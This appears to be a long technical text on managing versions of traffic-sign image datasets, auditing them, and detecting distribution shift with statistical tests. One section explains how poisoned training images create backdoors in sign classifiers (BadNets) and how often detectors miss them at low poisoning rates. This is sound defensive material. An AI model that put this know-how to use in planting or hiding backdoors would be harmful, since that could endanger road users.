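After a class is split, the developer can still compare old and new counts by adding the parts together. If version 1 has 3,000 images of "speed limit 60" and version 2 has 2,700 printed and 500 electronic ones, the developer should compare 3,000 with 3,200. Muralidhara and colleagues use a similar sum in training, to keep the network from forgetting old classes as it learns new ones. They add the new network's probabilities for the old class and for the classes split from it, and compare the total with the old network's probability for the old class. This avoids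 penalizing the new network for giving a more specific answer.

The new list of sign classes can also make accuracy appear to fall. A model that mistakes an electronic 60 for a printed one makes an error under the new list, but the driver still sees the right limit. If the developer scores both the old and new models on the old list, these errors no longer count.

Merging is harder to reverse, and the formal framework in *CLEO* does not cover it. When Zhao and colleagues built TS-1M, they merged categories with equivalent meanings and kept apart those that differed in number, direction or type of vehicle. This suits a worldwide benchmark, but a developer who merges Swedish prohibition signs, which have yellow backgrounds, with Czech ones, which have white backgrounds, can no longer count them separately without keeping the original labels. Zhao and colleagues manually reviewed all 454 categories,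 but this checks the class list and doesn't guarantee that every image is labelled correctly.

### Auditing a new version

The developer should audit the new version before training a release on it. The audit starts with a provenance record for each image, which gives its source, date, country, camera and upload trigger, and who or what assigned the label. The developer also stores a hash of each image, a short string computed from the file that changes if even one pixel does. By comparing the hashes of two versions, the developer can list exactly which images were added, removed or altered, and find exact duplicates. Hashes miss near-duplicates, because saving a picture at a different quality produces a new hash. They also don't detect an image that was already wrong when the developer first stored it.

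Next, a program runs schema checks to test whether each record follows the rules for a valid entry. These checks find labels that are not on the class list, recording dates in the future, speed limits without a unit, and sign outlines that extend beyond the picture. Such faults often point to a failed import. Schema checks don't catch an 80 sign labeled "60", because "60" is a valid label.

The developer then counts the originals by class, country, camera and date, and by combinations of these, because a class can lose images without its total changing. For example, all 400 Polish images of 80 signs might go missing in a failed import while 400 German ones arrive. The counts would also show the jump in electronic signs from 2% to 7.6%, and the developer could find the reason in the provenance records. A significance test can show whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, but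 not why it occurred. Counts don't reveal errors that balance out, as when annotators swap the labels of 50 images in one class with those of 50 in another.

Annotators' labelling habits change as new people join and the labelling guide grows. To measure this label drift, the developer has today's annotators relabel a random sample of old images without seeing the old labels. Any difference must come from the labelling, because the images are the same.

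Suppose 1,000 images are tagged for whether the digits are legible. The earlier annotators tagged 900 as legible, today's annotators tag 850 as legible, and the two groups agree on 910 images. By chance alone, they would agree on a proportion of 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance and equals (0.91 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Today's annotators are stricter, since 70 of the 90 disputed images went from legible to illegible and only 20 went the other way. If the developer trains only on legible images, the new version will contain fewer difficult ones, although signs on the road are no easier to read than before. Relabelling misses mistakes that both groups make, for instance because the guide is wrong.

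After these checks on the data, the developer trains a candidate model and compares it with the current one on a fixed test set. Both models are tested on the same images and labels, so a drop in accuracy on stop signs, for example, shows that the new version of the training set has made the model worse at recognizing them. The fixed set has no images of signs or from cameras introduced after it was collected, so it misses failures on them. It also becomes a weaker test over the years if the developer keeps choosing whichever model scores best on it.

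All images of one physical sign must stay together in either the training set or the test set. GTSRB follows this rule within a single collection, but the rule is harder to follow as a training set grows. A car may photograph a test sign again two years later and upload the picture for training. The developer can prevent this by giving each physical sign an identifier based on its position and the direction it faces, and permanently assigning that identifier to training or test. Errors in satellite positioning will cause some mismatches, so it is safer to assign all the signs at one junction to the same set.

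In TS-1M, Zhao and colleagues keep each original image and its altered copies on the same side of the split between training and test data. That rule alone would still allow the 30 GTSRB pictures of one German sign to end up on both sides, and the test score would then partly measure memorization of particular signs.

The last check uses a separate test set drawn at random from recent roads and labelled by people. It is used to find failures on new signs, redesigned signs and new cameras. Suppose the current model scores 98.0% on the fixed set and 94.0% on the recent one, while the candidate scores 97.9% and 96.5%. The new data has then raised the score on recent roads by 2.5 points and lowered the score on the fixed set by only 0.1 points. If the candidate scored 98.6% and 94.0% instead, it would have improved only on the older roads in the fixed set.

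A random sample contains too few rare signs to measure accuracy on them precisely. Among 2,000 recent signs, about 40 would be electronic, and a single error would change the measured accuracy on those by 2.5 percentage points. The developer therefore needs an additional sample of rare types and should report its results separately. The recent set can also fail to reflect changes in the law if annotators record only what is on the sign.

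### Poisoned images and backdoors

An outsider can also change a training set on purpose. Data poisoning means inserting or altering training examples so that the trained model makes errors the attacker wants. One possible result is a backdoor, where the model gives the attacker's chosen answer when an image contains a particular mark but otherwise works normally. Researchers call this mark a trigger, but it is unrelated to upload triggers.

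*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) defines the poisoning rate as the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the training set. The survey distinguishes dirty-label poisoning, where the attacker assigns a false label, from clean-label poisoning, where the attacker keeps the original label.

Poisoned data can come from any source the developer doesn't control, such as purchased or internet images. Carlton and Eshete also list vandals, because the signs they damage could end up in training data. They rate poisoning as unlikely but major in impact, a rating that includes a risk of accidents and deaths. Their risk score adds likelihood and impact, so poisoning gets 4 out of a possible 7, the same as accidental capture of the surroundings. A developer who ranked its work by this score alone would give the two equal priority, which is hard to justify because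 only poisoning could make cars ignore stop signs.

*BadNets* (2017) is the classic demonstration of training-data poisoning. It used 8,612 images of American signs in three broad classes, covering stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The researchers added falsely labeled images of signs with a small mark on them, and trained three models, each with a different mark. All three misclassified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed limits. On unmarked images, their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without the added images, and the paper concludes that the poisoned models would pass validation.

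However, accuracy on unmarked speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to between 76.3% and 84.7%, a drop that the averages do not show. A developer who compared the models class by class with an earlier, clean version would have had reason to look more closely.

The 2017 experiment also showed that a backdoor can survive further training. When the researchers retrained part of a backdoored model for American signs on clean Swedish signs, it classified 74.9% of unmarked images correctly but only 61.6% of marked ones. A comparable model without a backdoor classified 70.2% of the marked images correctly. Provenance records should therefore cover the starting network as well as the images.

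Later experiments confirm that overall accuracy is a poor way to detect backdoors. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested simple classifiers on small images of digits and clothing. The backdoors worked at least 96.7% of the time, while accuracy on clean images never fell by more than 3.3 percentage points, even with a fifth of the training data poisoned. Crude label flipping, by contrast, visibly lowered accuracy. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, explain that clean test data doesn't contain the attacker's mark, so the test never activates the backdoor.

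Class counts are no better at revealing a few poisoned images. If an attacker adds 20 images with false labels to a class of 2,000, the count rises by 1%. Chance alone makes the count vary by about 45 (the square root of 2,000) between random collections, so an increase of 20 doesn't stand out. With clean-label poisoning, an attacker can alter existing images without changing any count.

Specialised detectors do better, but their reported figures depend heavily on the share of images that are poisoned. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that its detector distinguished poisoned GTSRB images from clean ones with over 99% accuracy. But the researchers had poisoned half of the images and trained the detector on the same kind of poison. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, about 39 of the 39,209 training images would be poisoned. If the detector wrongly flagged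 0.89% of clean images, which matches its error rate on the faintest poison, it would raise about 349 false alarms, or about nine for each poisoned image.

Another approach is to inspect the trained model for signs of a backdoor. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) tested nine detectors on models trained on GTSRB. For an attack with a poisoning rate of 0.1%, they found the backdoor and identified the attacker's target class in 12% to 82% of trials, depending on the detector. The best detector also raised a false alarm in 26% of trials on clean models. Backdoors are easier to detect when more of the training data is poisoned. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, one detector succeeded in 54% of trials at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, whereas its developers had reported 95% at a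 rate of 5%.

In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier methods for finding individual poisoned images. On each of three general image sets, every one of these methods missed more than a fifth of the poisoned images under at least one attack. The team's own method needs about 30 trusted images per class. It represents each suspect image as a weighted mix of the trusted ones, then looks for a leftover deviation that many images in the class share. It found at least 98% of the poisoned images in every setting and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of clean images on average.

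The *SCR* experiments included no traffic signs, so nobody has yet shown that this works as well on them. The method would need 30 trusted images per class, or 1,290 for the 43 classes of GTSRB and 13,620 for the 454 categories of TS-1M, and rare signs may not have that many to spare. Rare signs also make class sizes uneven, and *RPP* (2026) finds that uneven class sizes let backdoors succeed with less poison and make existing detectors less accurate. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that poisoned and clean images become hard to separate when the developer retrains only the final part of an existing network.

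A trusted set is useful only if it is clean, and human inspection can't guarantee that. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images that kept their correct labels. The work they cite also found that five defences failed when less than 1% of their trusted images were poisoned. The audit's relabelling check would also miss poisoned images with correct labels, because the annotators would rightly confirm those labels.

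Han and colleagues' own method uses a few confirmed poisoned images alongside clean ones. In tests with backdoor-free poisoning on CIFAR-10, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. A developer has confirmed examples only after discovering an attack, so the method is better suited to removing poisoned images than to detecting an attack in the first place. The safest source for the trusted set is probably the developer's own test drives, with hashes stored on the day of recording. If poisoned images turn up in purchased or uploaded data, the developer can use the provenance records to remove everything from the same source and find out which releases were trained on those images.

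## Testing whether two sets of sign images differ

Two random samples of images from the same roads never match exactly, so a developer that compares 10,000 images from its reference set with 10,000 from this spring's field sample will find some difference whatever it measures. A two-sample test gives the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Developers usually raise an alarm when the p-value falls below 5%, which keeps the false alarm rate at 5%. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real change. Power grows with the number of images and the size of the change, and it also depends on what the developer measures in each image.

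### What to compare instead of pixels

A colour patch of 48 by 48 pixels contains 6,912 numbers, most of which depend on the light, the background and the exact position of the sign. Thousands of them can change if the detector places its crop one pixel further left, even though the sign is the same, whereas replacing a 30 sign with an 80 sign changes only the pixels around one digit. Tests on raw pixels therefore pick up a lot of variation unrelated to the sign's meaning, which can hide the changes that matter.

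Image metadata are the easiest alternative to interpret. They include the time, place and camera version stored with each image, as well as simple measurements such as average brightness and the width of the sign in pixels. If sign widths drop by a fifth in the month when a new lens arrives, the developer can check the new lens first. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) gives an example from chest X-rays. The heart looks larger when the beam enters from the front than from the back, so recording the direction helps distinguish a change in technique from a change in patients. But metadata can't reveal a change in something that nobody recorded, such as new figures on a warning sign.

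An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from an image shortly before its final answer. Images that the network treats as similar have similar embeddings. The developer can take embeddings from the sign classifier itself or from a large general-purpose vision model. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) favours general models for driving images, because the same monitoring then works whatever model the car uses. The classifier's embedding may not capture a feature that the classifier did not need to tell signs apart, such as the background colour of prohibition signs. A general model's embedding is more likely to capture the colour, but it also captures things other than the sign, such as trees behind it.

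The developer can also compare the classifier's outputs, either the predicted class or the confidence, which is the highest score. The car already computes both and can upload them without sending images that might show people's faces. But these outputs come from the model being examined, so a sign that it misreads with high confidence looks like an ordinary sign in the comparison.

### Comparing class counts with the chi-squared test

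For the chi-squared test, the developer makes a table with one row for each set of images and one column for each class. In each cell, O is the observed count and E is the count to expect if both sets had the same proportions, which is the row total times the column total divided by the grand total. The statistic is

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E,

summed over all cells. With C classes, the developer compares X² with a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom. For 43 classes, the 5% threshold is 58.1.

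A test across all classes has little power to detect a change in one class. Suppose the share of "speed limit 60" rises from 5% to 6% between two sets of 10,000 images, so the counts are 500 and 600 and the expected count is 550 in each. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are illustrative.) If the developer compares this class with all others combined, X² is 9.6, well above the threshold of 3.84 for a two-column table. In the 43-class table, X² averages 42 when nothing has changed, and the rise lifts the average only to about 52, still below the threshold of 58.1.

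The chi-squared approximation becomes unreliable when expected counts fall below about five, which is common for rare signs. Merging rare classes fixes this but hides changes within the merged group. Class counts also don't show that signs have become paler if the model still classifies them correctly.

When the counts come from predictions, a change in the model's errors looks the same as a change in the signs on the road. The counts also need a good reference for comparison. In *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*, Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021) applied four common outlier rules to the number of handwritten digits that a model assigned to each class. All four flagged some class as abnormal even when the data hadn't drifted, because they didn't account for how common each digit normally was. The chi-squared test avoids this mistake by comparing each class's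 share with its earlier share.

### Comparing confidence with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one number per image, such as confidence or brightness. F₁(z) is the fraction of the reference images with a value of z or less, and F₂(z) is the same fraction for the new images. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max |F₁(z) − F₂(z)|.

*MAGDiff* (2023) notes that when nothing has changed, the distribution of D doesn't depend on the distribution of the values being compared. The same threshold formula therefore works for confidence, brightness and sign width. For large samples of n and m images, the 5% threshold is about 1.358 × √((n + m) / (n × m)).

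For example, suppose 14% of the reference images have a confidence of 0.8 or less, compared with 21% of the new images, and the gap is no wider at any other confidence value. D is then 0.07. With 1,000 images in each set, the threshold is 0.061, so the developer gets an alarm. With 500 in each, the threshold is 0.086, so there is no alarm.

The KS test is poor at detecting changes that affect few images. If a new sign makes up 1% of the field sample and everything else stays the same, the true gap can't exceed 0.01, however much the new sign differs from the model's training images. Each set would need about 37,000 images for a gap of that size to reach the threshold. The test also misses changes in how two measurements are related. If small signs used to be dark and large ones bright, and this reverses, the separate distributions of size and brightness may stay the same.

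Ackerman and colleagues tested how well changes in a model's confidence can be used to detect a new class. They trained each model without one class, then added images of that class to its input data in rising proportions. They compared confidence before and after with tests such as KS and the t-test, which compares averages, and counted a proportion as detectable if at least half of 50 or more runs raised an alarm. With a neural network for handwritten digits, the missing digit became detectable at 1% or 2% of the data. With a simpler and less accurate digit model, it became detectable at 2% to 7%. On CIFAR-10, most missing classes became detectable at 6% to 14%, but cars never did. The team observed that models often mislabel images of a missing class with high confidence. The same may happen with new traffic signs that resemble familiar ones.

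### Comparing embeddings with maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings. It starts from a similarity function, or kernel, which gives 1 for two identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ), where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the embeddings and σ sets how quickly the similarity falls, typically based on the median distance in the data. With x for images from the reference set and y for images from the new set, the statistic is

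MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

If the average similarity is 0.62 within the reference set, 0.60 within the new set and 0.58 between them, MMD² is 0.62 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.06. If both sets come from the same distribution, images are about as similar to those in the other set as to those in their own, so MMD² is close to zero.

MMD² has no simple general threshold, so the developer uses a permutation test. The developer pools all the embeddings, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes MMD², repeating this, say, 999 times. If b of the shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + b) / (1 + 999). With b = 12, p is 0.013. The smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so a clear change and an enormous one can both give the same result.

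*Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) used MMD to compare day and night images from BDD100K, a public set of 100,000 driving images. It drew 1,000 images from each group, repeated the test 30 times and reported the average p-value. The repetitions show how stable the result is, but an average of p-values is not a p-value, so a 5% threshold on it doesn't give a 5% false alarm rate.

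MMD is even worse than KS at detecting rare changes. If only a share s of the images changes, the true MMD² is s² times what it would be if all of them had changed. For a new sign that makes up 1% of the images, that is one ten-thousandth. The number of image pairs to compare grows with the square of the sample size, from about 2 million for two sets of 1,000 images to about 20 billion for two sets of 100,000. MMD also doesn't show which images differ.

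### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

In a classifier two-sample test, the developer labels every reference image "old" and every field image "new", regardless of the signs in them. The developer trains a network on half of the images to predict these labels and measures its accuracy a on the other half. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the network can do no better than guess. For N held-out images, split equally between old and new, the test statistic is z = (a − 0.5) / √(0.25 / N), and a value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. With 2,000 held-out images, an accuracy of at least 52.2% is significant.

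The classifier's accuracy also gives a minimum size for the difference. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one kind of image. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* that this distance is at least 2 × (a − 0.5), where a is the classifier's true accuracy. A true accuracy of 53% means that some kind of image differs in frequency by at least 6 percentage points between the two distributions.

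The developer can also look at the images that the network most confidently labels "new". If they all show wet windscreens, the cause of the difference is fairly clear. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes in words how two sets of driving images differ. The method works on crops of individual objects, so a developer can trace each difference to a type of object.

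But the network will use any difference it can detect, including a change in compression setting or a slightly wider crop. As with any test set, all pictures of one sign must also stay in the same half. Otherwise the network can score well above 50% by memorizing individual signs, even if the roads haven't changed.

### The *Failing Loudly* comparison

Much of the later work builds on a comparison of methods by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*. They used CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. They trained their networks on one part of the data, altered another part, and checked whether each method detected the change.

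The alterations included adding random noise, rotating, moving and enlarging images, and making tiny changes calculated to fool a network. The team also removed images of one class to create a label shift, and combined some of these changes. They varied the strength of the changes and altered 10%, 50% or all of the images concerned. Each method tested between 10 and 10,000 images from the altered set at the 5% significance level, using five random splits of the data. The table gives the share of runs in which a method detected the shift, averaged over all the simulated shifts.

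| What the method compared | Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All class scores of a trained classifier | KS on each score | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted class only | Chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels | KS on each value | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Features from an untrained network | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
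| "Old" or "new" label | Classifier test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the scores of a trained classifier did best overall, as theory suggests it should. Rabanser and colleagues started from an earlier proof about label shift. The share of each predicted class depends on the true shares and the confusion matrix, which lists how often the model gives each answer for each true class. If that matrix is invertible, two different mixes of signs always produce different mixes of predictions. The matrix is not invertible if, for example, the model gives exactly the same mix of answers for speed limit 30 signs as for speed limit 80 signs. Replacing one with the other would then not change the overall mix of predictions.

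The proof doesn't cover blurred or rotated images, but the scores revealed many of these too. This is likely because the network has learned to respond to the features that separate the classes, so damage to those features changes its scores. The scores also contain more information than the predicted class, which stays the same if the score for the correct class falls from 0.95 to 0.60.

Testing fewer numbers also helps. The team divided the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so the correction was much smaller for ten class scores than for the 784 pixels of a digit. For two sets of 1,000 sign images, the same rule would set the KS threshold at about 0.086 for each of 43 scores and 0.112 for each of 6,912 pixel values.

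The detection rates behind the averages varied widely between shifts. With 1,000 images, the tests on class scores detected strong noise in 87% of runs but weak noise in only 10%, and using 10,000 images didn't improve the rate for weak noise. They detected the missing class in 40% of runs with 1,000 images and 70% with 10,000. With 1,000 images, the average detection rate was 54% when a tenth of the images had changed and 84% when all of them had. These figures can't be used to predict how often a test would detect a new camera or a new sign, because the averages depend on which alterations the team chose.

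The experiments also found a significant, unplanned difference between MNIST's original training and test sets, which were supposedly split at random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The KS test on the pixels of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the difference did not harm the classifier.

### Results since 2018

Tests on a model's outputs have not always performed best in later comparisons. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) used 130,486 photographs of retinas and a model that grades an eye disease caused by diabetes. They simulated field samples containing only certain groups, such as lower-quality photographs or patients with a second eye disease.

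The classifier test detected both of these shifts every time with 500 training images and 500 test images from each set. KS tests on the grading model's outputs did equally well on the second eye disease, which plausibly changes the model's answers, but had lower power for most other shifts. Doctors can't tell a patient's sex from such photographs, and only the classifier test detected a shift to all-female patients. It needed 30,000 training images to detect that shift 79% of the time.

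The result also depends on the network. With 1,000 training images and 500 test images, a 50-layer network detected the drop in image quality in every run, while a four-layer network detected it in 18% of runs. KS tests on outputs, by contrast, need no training images from the field, which helps if a carmaker can upload scores from its cars but few pictures.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, compared embeddings with outputs more directly. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise and lower contrast, and ran MMD tests with 200 images in each set for two diagnostic models. Tests on the embeddings detected a difference in 97% of cases, compared with 52% for tests on the models' raw outputs. The team then changed the embeddings themselves in directions that the models' final layers ignore, which left all the outputs the same.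 The embedding tests detected a difference in all six trials, and the output tests in none.

Embedding tests don't always detect more shifts than output tests. In a follow-up, Badea and colleagues deliberately shifted the outputs of two other networks. The output tests detected all four of the larger shifts, and the embedding tests detected none. Developers of sign recognisers therefore have good reason to run both kinds of test. A shift detected only in the embeddings suggests a change that doesn't currently affect the model's outputs, perhaps in the background, while a shift in the outputs shows that the model's answers have changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) also combines the two, to distinguish label shift from covariate shift.

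Several newer tests are designed for more power. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) modifies the classifier test so that it still works when the classifier is poor, and outperformed the ordinary version on blurred, swirled and noisy CIFAR-10 images. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) reports power close to one for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-10.1, a natural rather than simulated shift. *LOTTERY* (2026) addresses comparisons between a large reference set and very few new images, which is what a developer has when a rare sign first appears.

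Comparisons between two-sample tests are fair only if each test gets the same total number of images, including any it uses for training. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (2026) follows this rule. Results on small pictures of animals and vehicles may not carry over to signs, so developers should first try a new test on shifts they have created in their own data.

Lu and colleagues studied conditions closer to real driving, though their data are not sign images. They recorded the movements of automated test vehicles and the traffic around them, and collected about 177,000 segments of 10 to 15 seconds in which another road user cut in. A neural network condensed each segment into 64 numbers, and a classifier then predicted which period or place the segment came from. The driving software stayed the same within each comparison.

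The classifier's accuracy was 53.3% between different weeks in the same region and 66.5% between different regions in the same week. By the formula for total variation, these accuracies correspond to differences of at least about 7 and 33 percentage points. The team traced the weekly difference to more U-turns on the test routes, more large vehicles cutting in, and roadworks. Yet the share of segments with uncomfortable driving hardly changed, at 6.24% in one period and 6.08% in the other.

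### Large fleets and repeated pictures

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data. The KS threshold is 0.061 for two samples of 1,000 images and 0.0061 for two samples of 100,000. If a software update makes images slightly brighter and D is 0.01, the test will probably not detect the change in the small samples but almost certainly will in the large ones. A carmaker with a large fleet can therefore expect frequent alarms about trivial differences.

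P-values from permutation tests have the opposite problem, because they can't fall below a minimum set by the number of shuffles. Lu and colleagues created one small and one large shift in artificial data, which a classifier could detect with 53.1% and 64.9% accuracy respectively. Both shifts had a p-value of 0.012, the lowest possible with about 80 shuffles.

The developer should therefore report the size of the difference with a margin of error. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* found p-values volatile on real data and favors distance measures with uncertainty bounds. *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning* (2025) uses D to measure the distance between traffic patterns at junctions, without testing for significance. The developer can also set a minimum distance below which it takes no action. But a small distance isn't always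 harmless. A D of 0.01 may mean that confidence has fallen slightly on all images, or sharply on 1% of them because they show a new sign.

The formulas so far assume that every image is independent of the others. Successive frames of one sign are not, and *Detecting Dataset Drift and Non-IID Sampling via k-Nearest Neighbors* (2023) names several frames from the same video as a typical way for dependent data to get into an image set. The rise in "speed limit 60" from 5% to 6% shows how much this matters. If all 10,000 images in each set are independent,

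z = (0.06 − 0.05) / √(0.055 × 0.945 × 2 / 10,000) = 3.1,

where 0.055 is the average share. The p-value is about 0.002, which looks convincing.

The result changes if the 10,000 images are 30 frames each of about 333 signs, and the predicted classes of frames from the same sign have a correlation of 0.8. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model predicts the same class for every frame of a sign. The design effect, the factor by which this clustering inflates the variance, is 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.8 = 24.2. The 10,000 images are then only as informative as 413 independent ones, and z falls to 3.1 / √24.2, or about 0.6. The p-value is about 0.5, so chance could easily explain the rise. With human labels instead of predictions, all frames of a sign have the same class, so the correlation is 1 and the design effect is 30.

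The simplest remedy is to use one image per sign or to average the scores over each sign's frames. In a permutation test, the developer can keep every frame and shuffle whole signs between the groups. If the test compares brightness or weather, even images of different signs are not independent when the same car passed the signs on the same rainy evening, so the developer needs to shuffle whole drives instead.

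### Many tests, countries and seasons

A developer who tests each of 43 sign classes at the 5% significance level has an 89% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and nothing has changed. If the developer repeats the tests for each of 12 countries in each of four seasons, that makes 2,064 tests, and the developer should expect about 100 false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For 43 classes, the threshold for each test is 0.05 / 43, or about 0.0012. Even the rise from 5% to 6% with fully independent images would not count as significant, because its p-value is 0.0019. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but loses less power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 43, the next with 0.05 / 42 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

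The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, which is a weaker guarantee than Bonferroni or Holm gives. For K tests, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k / K, then flags the tests with the k smallest p-values. This basic version assumes that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. If five tests have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.014, 0.03 and 0.2, Bonferroni flags one, Holm three and Benjamini-Hochberg four.

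Benjamini-Hochberg suits a broad search, where a false alarm means an engineer spends an hour looking at images. For a short list of signs where a missed change would be dangerous, such as stop signs, the developer can choose the tests before looking at the data and correct only for the number of tests on that list. Otherwise, adding tests for harmless differences makes it harder to detect dangerous ones. Repeating the same tests every month also produces more false alarms and requires methods designed for repeated testing.

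A change in the mix of countries or seasons can also change the overall data when the signs themselves have not changed. Suppose electronic signs make up 2% of signs in one country and 10% in another. If the first country supplies 80% of the images one year and 60% the next, the overall share rises from 3.6% to 5.2%, although neither country has put up new signs. Real changes can also cancel out. If the share falls from 6% to 4% in one country and rises from 4% to 6% in another that supplies the same number of images, the overall share stays at 5%.

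The developer can avoid both errors by stratifying, which means comparing images from similar places and conditions, such as Polish winter images with earlier Polish winter images. Hossain and colleagues distinguish drift in illumination, weather, season and camera, and the developer could stratify by any of these. The results of Lu and colleagues suggest stratifying by place first, since they found far larger differences between regions than between weeks.

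Strata quickly become small, however. If the developer divides 10,000 images among 12 countries and four seasons, each of the 48 strata has about 208 images, or only seven signs at 30 frames per sign. A stratified permutation test makes better use of the data. It shuffles signs only between old and new images from the same country and season, then adds up the squared differences over all strata so that opposite changes in two countries don't cancel out. This produces a single p-value that a change in the mix of countries can't affect.

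### When a test finds no difference

A p-value above 5% means that the data are compatible with no change, but they may be equally compatible with a large one. In the example with 30 frames per sign, the measured rise was one percentage point and z was 0.6. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 4.1 points, so the share of "speed limit 60" may have stayed at 5% or almost doubled. Reporting "no drift detected" would be accurate but would mislead most readers.

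The developer can calculate in advance how many signs it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6% in a single test, each set must contain single images of about 8,200 different signs. Taking more frames of each sign reduces this number only a little. With 30 frames per sign and a correlation of 0.8 between them, each set would still need about 6,600 signs, or almost 200,000 images.

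A developer that wants to show that nothing important has changed needs an equivalence test. Before looking at the data, the developer chooses the largest change it will tolerate, such as one percentage point in either direction. It can then claim equivalence at the 5% level only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies within that range. For a class that makes up 5% of the signs, this takes about 2,600 independent signs in each set, even if the two measured shares are identical.

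## Testing month after month and estimating the errors a change causes

A developer who tests every month's field sample for a shift will eventually get a false alarm. With a 5% significance level and nothing changing on the road, twelve independent monthly tests have a 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing each of 43 sign classes every month means 516 tests a year and about 26 false alarms. A Bonferroni correction could account for all these tests, but the developer would have to know in advance how long the model will stay in use.

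Repeated testing is less likely to raise a false alarm if the developer keeps adding to one sample instead of starting a new one each month, because successive tests then share most of their data. Ackerman and colleagues simulated this with 100 random numbers whose true average never changed. They tested the average after the 20th number and again after each later one. At the 5% level, these 81 tests produced at least one false alarm in 23% of runs, whereas 81 independent tests would do so in 98.4%.

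The developer can also give each later test a smaller share of the permitted false-alarm probability. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, examine a rule in which the i-th test gets a share proportional to 1/i². If the shares add up to 5%, the significance threshold is 3.0% in the first month, 0.02% in the twelfth and 0.0008% in the sixtieth. The chance of any false alarm across all the tests stays below 5%, but after five years only a very large change would count as significant.

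A less strict aim is a long average run length, which is the average time between false alarms. A monthly test at the 5% level has an average run length of 20 months. Ackerman and colleagues warn that one false alarm per 100 observations may be far too many when each alarm leads to retraining, and suggest a rate such as one per 5,000. They use change-point models, which split the data at every possible moment, compare the parts before and after each split, and keep the largest difference. The alarm threshold rises over time so that the risk of a false alarm stays the same at each step. The split with the largest difference also gives an estimated date for the change, which the developer can compare with software update dates.

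### Adding up small changes with CUSUM

A change that is too small to stand out in any one week can be obvious over several months. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, adds up weekly deviations from normal:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k).

Here z_t might be the share of low-confidence readings in week t, measured in standard deviations above its normal average. The developer subtracts a small allowance k each week so that ordinary variation doesn't add up, and raises an alarm when S_t reaches a chosen limit.

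The numbers in this section's worked examples are illustrative. Suppose k is 0.5, the limit is 5 and every week's share is one standard deviation above normal. No single week would be significant at the 5% level, but the sum grows by 0.5 a week and reaches the limit in week 10. Because the sum never falls below zero, years of good results can't offset a later deterioration.

CUSUM needs a reliable baseline. It relies on likelihood ratios, which require the developer to know the distributions before and after the change, as Ackerman and colleagues point out in their later paper. The baseline average also has to come from the same season as the data being tested, or the sum will climb every winter.

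### Betting that the data have changed

Conformal test martingales don't require the developer to know the distribution of the data before or after a change. They assume only that the data are exchangeable as long as nothing changes, meaning that every order of the images is equally likely. *WATCH* describes how they work. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) explains that they can find the moment when data switch from one distribution to another because the switch breaks exchangeability.

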